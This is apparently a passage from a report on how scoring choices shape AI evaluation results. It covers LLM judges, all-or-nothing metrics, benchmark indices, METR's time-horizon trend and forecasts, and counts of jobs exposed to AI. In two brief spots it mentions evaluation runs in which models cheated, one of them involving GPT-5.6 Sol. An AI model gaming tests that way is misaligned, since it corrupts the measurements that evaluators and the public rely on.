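Zhang also tried other judge models, and GLM-5 found more harm than the rest. But Zhang ran GLM-5 only with the prompt wording that had been strictest with Claude, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the prompt. Like Yorke's study, Zhang's had no human labels to show which prompt was right. The obvious next step would be to have people label a sample of the disputed responses, though they would also need a definition of harm and might well disagree, particularly about copyright.

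### All-or-nothing scores and apparent jumps

The metric can also affect whether progress looks gradual or sudden. In the early 2020s, researchers described "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the metric. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the improvement became much smoother.

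Suppose an answer takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent. The model's average score is *p* if the metric gives credit for each correct step, and *p*¹⁰ if it requires a perfect answer. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the all-or-nothing score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7%, 34.9% and 100%. On a test of 50 questions, models with *p* of 0.5 and 0.6 would probably both score zero, so a chart of all-or-nothing scores would show no progress followed by a sharp rise.

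Both metrics rank these models in the same order, since *p*¹⁰ rises whenever *p* does, but the gaps between the models' scores differ in size. Changing the metric can therefore overturn a claim that AI progress is accelerating without changing which model scores higher.

One reply is that people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program that fails at its last step may be worthless. If a model's reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its chance of completing 100 steps without error rises from 37% to 90%. That is a real change in what the model can be used for, even if it comes from steady improvement.

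Another reply is that some jumps remain under smoother metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain level. This also happened with continuous metrics. The formula *p*¹⁰ is a simplification too, because real models can notice and correct their mistakes. And a smooth metric found after the jump is of limited use to anyone forecasting a dangerous ability, because they need to pick the metric beforehand and know how it relates to success on the whole task.

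It is sensible to report both metrics, because partial credit shows progress earlier and complete success shows whether the model can do the job. Analysts face a similar choice when they pick the reliability level for a time horizon, which comes from a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the horizon at 80% reliability as well as the usual 50%.

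### The wording of questions and answers

The model being tested is also sensitive to wording, sometimes in places an evaluator wouldn't think to look. Evaluators often score multiple-choice tests by calculating the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and taking the most probable option as its answer. This method uses little compute and doesn't require the model to write anything. However, a model may lose marks because the correct option uses phrasing that was rare in its training data.

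To isolate this effect, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained small English and Spanish models on the same material, machine-translated for the Spanish version, so the models should have known roughly the same things. On a set of easy science questions, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3%. Longer texts are less probable, so the researchers adjusted for the length of the answer options, and the gap depended on how they did it. It was 5.9 points when they adjusted for characters and 8.0 when they adjusted for tokens. When the models had to write their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

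Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the scoring, although an exact-match test on which both models score only 33% may be too crude to detect a small difference in knowledge. Janeiro and colleagues propose rewording every option several ways and using the most probable version of each. This reduced the gaps on their benchmarks to below one point and had similar benefits for open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. Analysts must still choose between taking the best wording, which tests whether the model knows a fact in any form, and averaging the wordings, which tests whether it knows the fact reliably.

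Wording and layout in the rest of the prompt can matter just as much. Janeiro and colleagues cite 2023 research in which superficial formatting changes moved scores by up to 76 points, though that is an extreme case from older models. In Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark they also cite, changes that preserved the meaning lowered frontier models' performance by up to 12% and reversed the order of models in most comparisons. A ranking from one prompt is therefore weak evidence when the scores are close. A simple remedy is to run several wordings and publish the range of scores.

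### Combining benchmarks into one index

An index that combines many benchmarks depends less on the quirks of any one of them, but it introduces new choices, the first of which is how to scale the scores. Suppose the leading models score between 94% and 96% on one benchmark and between 20% and 60% on another. In a plain average, the second benchmark almost entirely determines how the models rank, even though both have equal weight. Standardising the scores would give both benchmarks the same influence, but it would also magnify differences on the first that may be mostly noise.

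Missing scores are a bigger problem. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which covered only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. If model A has reported scores of 90% on each of two easy tests, while model B has 92% on each and 50% on a hard one, their averages are 90% and 78%. Model B looks worse even though it scored higher on both tests they share. Developers also have a reason to leave out weak results, so the gaps are unlikely to be random.

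An analyst can restrict the index to tests with scores for every model, but that discards most of the data. Replacing each missing score with an average keeps the data but did poorly in Lin and Lin's comparison, which tested how well each method predicted model rankings on held-back benchmarks. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.65 with averages and 0.78 for a similar method that used only reported scores.

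Their own approach, like Epoch AI's capabilities index, fits a curve for each benchmark to put easy and hard tests on a common scale:

expected score = Φ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model that skips a hard test no longer gains an automatic advantage. But the method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability across very different subjects.

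Equal weights give an ability more influence when several benchmarks test it, so an index with five coding benchmarks and one on law is mostly a coding index. Lin and Lin reduce the weight of benchmarks whose descriptions resemble each other. Two identical entries get half a unit each, and a benchmark unlike any other gets a full unit. When they listed some benchmarks more than once, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking under this scheme and 1.95 under equal weights. The scheme could do worse than equal weights when models had reported different benchmarks, because a model with only one of two identical entries got half the intended weight for that ability. Lin and Lin therefore calculated the weights separately for each model.

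Down-weighting isn't always right, since a second coding benchmark also adds new evidence about coding. The two schemes predicted the held-back rankings about equally well, with correlations of 0.839 and 0.840 in the stricter of two comparisons, so predictive accuracy is no reason to prefer either. The choice depends on what the index is for, as with the mix of subjects within a single test.

### Signs that the scoring carries the result

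Readers can use arithmetic to check how much some scoring choices matter. If a report lists 200 runs, of which 120 passed and 30 are missing because of cheating or crashes, the success rate is 60% when the missing runs count as failures, 71% when the analyst drops them and 75% when they count as successes. The model passes more than half the time under all three methods, but whether it beats a rival that scored 65% depends on the method. Readers can't do this check if the report doesn't give the number of excluded runs. Exclusions mostly among the hardest tasks are a particularly bad sign.

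A report that uses an LLM judge should give the judge's exact model version and prompt, and the result of a rerun with nothing changed. A one-point lead means little if a rerun moves the score by one point. If the report draws conclusions about individual responses, readers also need the share of verdicts that changed, because verdicts can change while the total stays the same. Agreement with human graders on a sample is even better evidence.

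A sudden jump in scores is worth checking if the metric is all-or-nothing and the earlier models all score near zero. A change in the metric, prompt or judge at the same time as the model is also worth checking, unless the evaluator rescored the older models. For an index, removing one benchmark at a time shows whether the leader changes. A specification curve tests many combinations of scoring choices, but it requires item-level results, and many reports publish only the totals.

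## Fitting a capability trend: the METR time horizon

Turning scored runs into a trend takes two more steps. The evaluator fits a curve to each model's results, which reduces hundreds of passes and failures to one number, and then fits a line through the numbers for successive models. The best-known measure produced this way is METR's time horizon, which expresses AI progress in hours of human work. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the time-horizon chart helped build support for slowing AI development. METR publishes its code and much of its data, so outsiders have been able to redo the analysis with different choices.

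### From pass rates to a horizon

METR first needs a length for each task. It times skilled people on the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used for most of 2026, METR had no valid timings and relied on an expert's figure. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this formula:

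p = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and p is one half. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

p / (1 − p) = (*h* / *t*)^β

If the slope is 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. If it is 0.5, the task has to be four times shorter to have the same effect. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is:

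80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a slope of 1 gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours, and a slope of 0.5 gives 45 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ fourfold in the length of task they complete 80% of the time. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, imply a slope of about 0.6.

The same two numbers, *h* and β, determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. As METR points out, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten its curve. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of solving every task of that length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed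 another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In the second step, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂(*h*) = *a* + *d* / *D*

Here, *d* is the release date and *D* is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025.

### METR's audit of its own analysis

In March 2026, METR published an audit of these calculations, prompted by a mistake it had just fixed. Its code had included regularisation, a penalty that pulls estimates towards zero, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve crosses the 50% line further out for strong models, so removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tested many choices that, unlike this error, were defensible. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to them because it was closest to the limit of what the tasks could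 measure. Some figures below are approximate because METR gives them only as percentage changes.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

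The shape of the curve matters because, under the standard fit, a few failures on trivial tasks can add hours to a model's horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the formula predicts 99.9% success on a one-minute task. Models occasionally fail such tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so the fitted slope is shallower. A slope of 0.6 predicts about 98% success, which fits the occasional failure better but also stretches the curve at the long end, where there were no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it.

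METR tried about a dozen alternatives to its standard curve, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared them by cross-validation, leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and checking how well each method predicted the results on that family from the remaining data. The version with a single slope for all models predicted best, though several others, including the standard one, came close. For Opus 4.6, a horizon of just over 8 hours fits the cross-validation results slightly better than the published 12.

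Restricting the data to private tasks, which models are less likely to have seen in training, changed most 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because the restriction removed a few public tasks in machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which its predecessor had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is good at that kind of optimisation problem. If so, the full set gives the fairer estimate, but those few tasks accounted for almost five hours of the horizon.

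METR was least sure about the task lengths. It estimated that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, just as the top scorers on an exam tend to have been lucky. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon should be about a third lower, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

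METR concluded that the sample of tasks matters more than the analysis, and that most reasonable alternatives stay inside the confidence intervals. METR calculates those intervals by repeatedly redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Every row of the table falls inside it, though the last one only barely. If the analyst also assumes that models fail at least 0.5% of the time on even the easiest tasks, the estimate drops to 5 hours 9 minutes, slightly below the interval.

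Nearly all of METR's changes to the analysis lowered the 50% horizon, so the published figure for Opus 4.6 was close to the top of the range they produced. None of these choices mattered as much as the scoring of cheating did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two meanings of 80% reliability

Analysts disagree about whether METR's figures for the 80% horizon are too high or too low. In early 2026, an independent reanalysis applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and difficulty together, as Lin and Lin's index does. METR's formula treats all one-hour tasks as equally hard. The reanalysis let difficulty vary and found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for models as an average task 4.7 times as long.

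Because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty, "80% success on one-hour tasks" could refer to a task of medium difficulty or to one picked at random. Suppose a model always solves a third of the one-hour tasks, solves another third 80% of the time and never solves the rest. Its success rate is 80% on a task of medium difficulty but 60% on a random one. The reanalysis called the first kind of figure "typical" and the second "marginal". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was under a minute, compared with METR's published 15 minutes. The marginal figure is the relevant one for someone who delegates tasks without knowing which will be hard.

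METR staff replied that their method was already closer to the marginal definition, since the curve at one hour reflects every attempt at every one-hour task, including the hard ones. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal definition was right, but the statistician's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons for recent leading models about twice as long as METR's, not many times shorter. The disagreement probably comes from the tasks with no human timings. If an expert guesses one hour for a task that takes five, the task will look unusually hard for its length. The reanalysis counted such errors as real differences in difficulty, while the statistician dealt with those tasks separately.

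An 80% horizon is therefore much less certain than it might appear from METR's chart, and 99% horizons cannot currently be measured. METR estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost none broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

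METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve that they constrained never to slope downwards. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

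To check whether the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian compared predictions on task families left out of the fit. On all twelve scores they used, their curves did better than the single-slope formula that had done best in METR's own comparison. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. METR had tried splines before without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model and had too few tasks to do that well.

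Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the points on METR's chart. So the chart seems to track ability well even where its conversion into minutes is wrong. That is reassuring about the trend, but not about comparisons such as "a 15-minute model is nearly four times as capable as a 4-minute model".

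Outside software, the time a task takes humans is a less useful measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that it predicted AI success poorly in video understanding. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. Taken together, the domains showed a similar rate of growth, though results for individual benchmarks were noisy.

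### Why the doubling time is steadier than the level

In late November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* carried the uncertainty about human task times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

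If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings, so it shifts a forecast date by about five months if horizons double every four months. A tenfold error shifts it by only 13 months at that pace, or by 23 months if horizons double every seven months.

The shape of the success curve doesn't matter much for the trend either. In a reply to *how to game the metr plot*, a post criticizing how little data the chart uses, a METR researcher noted that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still give an exponential trend. The researcher thought the trend was exponential because the task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of length contains a similar number of tasks. If the share of these tasks that models solve grows steadily, and models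 fail more often on longer tasks, their time horizons grow exponentially.

An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 16-hour tasks. A model family whose time horizon appears to double four times in 16 months, from 1 hour to 16, has really doubled it three times, from 1 hour to 8. Its doubling time is 5.3 months, not 4. The same error matters less over the full range of METR's tasks, whose lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. Losing one of those 13 lengthens the doubling time by about 8%. The long-run trend is therefore much better established than any recent acceleration.

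METR and ErnestScribbler have each identified a possible source of such an error. Most of METR's longer tasks have no human timings, and the METR economist Tom Cunningham has warned that consistently misjudging their length would distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, though only METR has the data to test this. Doing so would make those tasks look too short and progress look too slow.

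The doubling time is also robust only under METR's definition of the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used the same human data but defined the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. People also fail more often on long tasks, so the reliability a model has to beat falls as tasks get longer. By this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. This definition suits the question of when AI will overtake people, but the resulting horizon depends heavily on how often METR's participants failed, and METR says they often failed for irrelevant reasons.

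The estimated doubling time also depends on which models are included. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling about every three and a half months. Either a long or a short window can be reasonable, since a longer one has more data and a shorter one better describes the current pace if the pace has changed. Comparing doubling times therefore requires knowing the first and last model behind each.

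### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, the best models were solving too many of METR's tasks for the suite to measure them well, even though METR had enlarged it in January for Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). That update re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models from the first version, and most of the new estimates fell inside the earlier intervals. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

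On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published a larger revision, along with robustness checks and an appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the revision added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The exponential trend has therefore continued on a harder set of tasks.

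The longer tasks address the most obvious weakness of the old suite, which had too few long tasks to constrain the upper end of the curve. Human completion times are still in doubt, because timing even one person on a week-long task is expensive. Nguyen and Fithian also warned in October that difficulty is not guaranteed to keep rising steadily with length for longer tasks, and that another flat or steep stretch could appear. If difficulty were flat between, say, 20 and 60 hours, a small gain in ability would produce a large jump in the time horizon.

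Models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's time horizon mainly measures work that a computer can check, which is also the kind developers can most easily train models to do.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between such work and real research is enormous. He converted Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR-style horizons and got 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon implied by Google's (about 9 minutes). He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more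 slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one.

Naam is right that a METR horizon doesn't carry over directly to everyday research, and METR agrees. His ratios are less reliable. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and 80% horizons vary most with the method. Some real requests may also be impossible as written, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of them were, no model could succeed on more than 75% of requests, so even a perfect assistant would have no 80% horizon.

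### From a trend to a date

Forecasters often extend METR's line to estimate when AI will be able to do a month's or a year's work. The date depends first on the doubling time. If the horizon in November 2026 was 40 hours, it would have to double about twice more to reach a working month of 167 hours, and 5.6 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
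|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |

Even at the slower pace, the horizon would reach a working month well before 2030, the date METR got by extending the original trend, so that forecast now looks too cautious. Cotra, who has since joined METR, made a similar mistake over a shorter period. In January 2026 she expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend alone implied slightly less than 20 hours. Within two months Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. The working week that METR reported in November is at the top of her range, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

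All these dates assume that growth stays exponential, and the data can't show whether it will. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) notes that METR's line had an R² of 0.98, meaning release date accounted for 98% of the variation in log horizons. A fit that close shows that horizons grew quickly and fairly smoothly, but other curves can fit almost as well. METR compared the exponential only with a straight line and a hyperbola, using models released up to March 2025, and found that the exponential fitted much better. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown, but acknowledged that the early part of such a curve looks exponential.

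The item-response reanalysis fitted four curves to data up to December 2025: one exponential, two that grow faster than exponentially, and one that levels off. They fitted about equally well, with the same average prediction error to three decimal places, but gave very different forecasts. The curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month. METR staff objected that data going back to 2019 would favour exponential or slightly faster growth. When the reanalysis included the older models, the four curves still fitted almost equally well, although none of them closely matched a visible change of pace around 2024. The horizons METR has reported since then are probably evidence against an early levelling-off, but they don't show whether growth is exponential or slightly faster.

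This uncertainty matters little over a few doublings, because the exponential and faster-than-exponential curves are still close together, but over longer periods it outweighs the other uncertainties. One can reasonably argue that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI that could do anything a person can would have no upper limit on its time horizon, but forecasters have to assume how soon that happens. METR notes that the AI Futures Project's timelines model has one parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, and that changing it can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

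## Counting the jobs exposed to AI

Estimates of how AI will affect work often start with a count of exposed jobs, meaning jobs where AI could speed up enough of the tasks. The standard figures come from Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who in 2023 had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks in American jobs. They estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected (cited in Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, *The Jagged Global Economy*, 2026). Analysts can change the count of exposed workers by tens of millions without changing their view of what AI can do.

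### From a list of tasks to a number of workers

Most indices begin with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Its version 30.2 covers 923 occupations. A rater, either a person or a language model, judges whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality, and puts the task in one of four classes:

- E0: AI could not halve the time.
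- E1: a general-purpose AI system could do it alone.
- E2: AI could do it only with further software or a connection to the employer's own systems.
- E3: AI could do it only if it can also interpret images.

An E0 task scores 0 and an E1 task scores 1. E2 and E3 tasks get partial credit, *d*, which Eloundou and colleagues set at one half. The score of an occupation is the weighted average of its task scores:

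score = share of time in E1 + *d* × share of time in E2 or E3

The analyst then picks a cutoff, often 0.5, and counts everyone who works in an occupation above it.

Suppose workers in a job spend 40% of their time on directly exposed tasks, 40% on tasks that need further software and 20% on unexposed tasks. The job scores 0.4 + 0.4*d*, so it passes a cutoff of 0.5 only if *d* is above 0.25. All of its workers count as exposed if *d* is 0.5, which gives a score of 0.6, but none of them do if *d* is 0.2, which gives 0.48.

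The credit also changes what the cutoff means. When both are one half, a job passes if it has more directly exposed time than unexposed time, however much time lies in between. If the cutoff stays at one half but there is no credit, more than half the job's time must be directly exposed. With full credit, a job passes if less than half its time is unexposed. These are three different definitions of an exposed job, and readers can't tell which one a report uses if it gives only the cutoff.

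The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks by whether O*NET lists them as core or supplemental, while others estimate the time spent on each. Suppose the job above consists of ten tasks, of which two are directly exposed, four need software and four are unexposed. With *d* at one half, the job scores 0.4 and fails if tasks are weighted equally, but scores 0.6 and passes if they are weighted by time. Any average also assumes that tasks contribute separately to the job. Murugan and colleagues note the objection that two jobs with the same score can fare very differently if, in one of them, an unexposed task delays all the others.

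### Credit for software that nobody has built

Mouchel and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They asked seven open-weight models (14 to 32 billion parameters) to rate every task in every occupation. The instructions described a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and use office software but has no special access to company systems. The models rated each task with and without added context, which included up to five news or research passages, six facts about working conditions in the occupation, and instructions to split the task into parts and judge it by the part that takes the most time. Mouchel and colleagues then combined the seven ratings, using either equal weights or weights calibrated to match people's recorded use of Claude.

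The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that scored above 0.5. Both newer indices in the table include the context.

| Credit *d* | Eloundou et al. ratings | New index, uncalibrated | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

On the Eloundou ratings, the exposed share of the workforce runs from about 4% to 57%, even though every task keeps the same label. The range is narrower on the new indices because the newer models put only 12 to 24% of tasks in E2 or E3, compared with 41% in the older ratings. Six of the seven newer models also put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had. These two differences explain why the comparison between the calibrated index and the older ratings reverses as *d* rises.

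Some of the difference reflects three years of progress in AI, since a system that can browse the web and edit spreadsheets needs less additional software. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, probably because they spend most of their time at live proceedings. But the models, instructions and definitions all changed at once, so their effects can't be separated in this comparison.

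The cutoff makes the count more sensitive to *d* than the underlying scores are. As *d* goes from 0 to 1, average exposure on the Eloundou ratings rises about fourfold, from 0.15 to 0.56, while the number of workers above the cutoff rises more than thirteenfold. When the score of an occupation with a million workers goes from 0.49 to 0.51, the count rises by a million. The average is therefore useful alongside any headcount.

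Context and calibration also changed the count. With *d* at one half, the new index put 69.0 million workers above the cutoff with neither, 49.9 million with calibration alone, 39.0 million with context alone and 30.1 million with both. Context mainly lowered the scores and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. It made the models slightly worse at separating physical from non-physical work, though they still did better than the Eloundou ratings. Mouchel and colleagues tested the parts of the context only together, so it isn't clear which part lowered the scores.

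Calibration lowered the count because only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded Claude use, and the best fit to data that were mostly zeros gave about half the weight to the model with the lowest ratings. Calibration also shifted exposure towards better-paid work, where Claude's users are concentrated. Average exposure in the best-paid fifth of workers was 2.8 times that in the worst-paid fifth on the Eloundou ratings, 3.9 times with context alone and 4.9 times with context and calibration. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated index for describing what AI can do. This seems right because low use of one company's product is weak evidence that AI couldn't help with a task.

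For every value of *d*, both indices in the table matched Claude use across occupations better than the Eloundou ratings did, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.70 against 0.51 to 0.64. Their lead was largest when only direct exposure counted. At the usual one half, however, the uncalibrated index's lead was small enough to be due to chance. The calibrated index and the Eloundou ratings ranked occupations very similarly when *d* was one half or more (a rank correlation of 0.92), but much less similarly when it was zero (0.54).

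Mouchel and colleagues call the choice of *d* normative because the right value depends on what the index is for. A government planning ten years of retraining has reason to give nearly full credit, but a government deciding whom to help this winter has reason to give very little.

One could object that *d* is a forecast of how much of the missing software companies will build. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, interpret the usual one half as a scenario in which about half of the feasible integrations spread in the near term. They also estimated which weight best fits British workers' reports of using AI. The best-fitting weight averaged about a third for eight of their nine rating models but was 2.04 for the ninth, and six of the nine confidence intervals included one half. Evidence can therefore narrow down the weight that fits present use, though not yet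 by much. A forecaster should treat *d* as an assumption to test and update. But Mouchel and colleagues are right that someone has to choose *d* when an index is used to decide who gets help.

### Levels change more than rankings

Henseke and colleagues also tested how much the ratings depend on the model that produces them. They gave nine models from three companies the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of a task and an occupational group, then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each task was. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model. The order of the ratings was much more stable, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.74 to 0.92.

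The time-saving rule had a similar effect. Their standard question was whether AI could save a quarter of the time on a task. Raising this to half, with everything else the same, cut the share of jobs above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but hardly changed the ranking of workers (a correlation of 0.91).

Running the same model again made little difference, but switching between versions of Google's Gemini changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model, so a report should name the exact version. Henseke and colleagues use ranks in all their later analyses. This is sensible for comparing occupations, but ranks don't show how many jobs are exposed. Nine models trained on the same articles about AI and work may also make the same mistakes, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal that.

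### Abilities, patents, ratings and usage

Ratings of tasks are one of four main kinds of exposure measure. An older kind starts from human abilities. Felten and colleagues took ten applications of AI, used a survey of crowd workers to link each to the abilities that jobs require, and at first gave all ten equal weight. In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), they gave all the weight to language modelling. A third kind, developed by the economist Michael Webb, compares the text of AI patents with descriptions of tasks. The newest kind uses logs of conversations with products such as Claude and Microsoft Copilot.

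These approaches broadly agree. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) compared several measures for their review *AI and jobs* and found that they converge on high-wage occupations, whereas earlier waves of automation mostly affected routine manual and clerical work. But much of the agreement comes from the easy distinction between physical work and everything else. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) presents an index of which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning, or trial and error with feedback. Across occupations, the index correlates with the Eloundou measure at 0.91 to 0.92. Removing physically infeasible tasks from both lowers the correlation to between 0.38 and 0.43.

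Mouchel and colleagues found something similar when they checked the Eloundou ratings against Claude use. A task that people use Claude for is rated higher than one they don't use it for about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Among tasks rated at least partly exposed, the figure is 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newer models reached 64 to 67% on this harder comparison. The standard ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to whether office work is more exposed than construction, but a poor guide to which office tasks people use AI for.

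*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares ratings with a measure based on simulations. At a moderate threshold, the two agreed closely that the exposed jobs are those that depend on reading, writing and speaking. At a high threshold they diverged, and a more varied set of jobs counted as exposed under the simulations.

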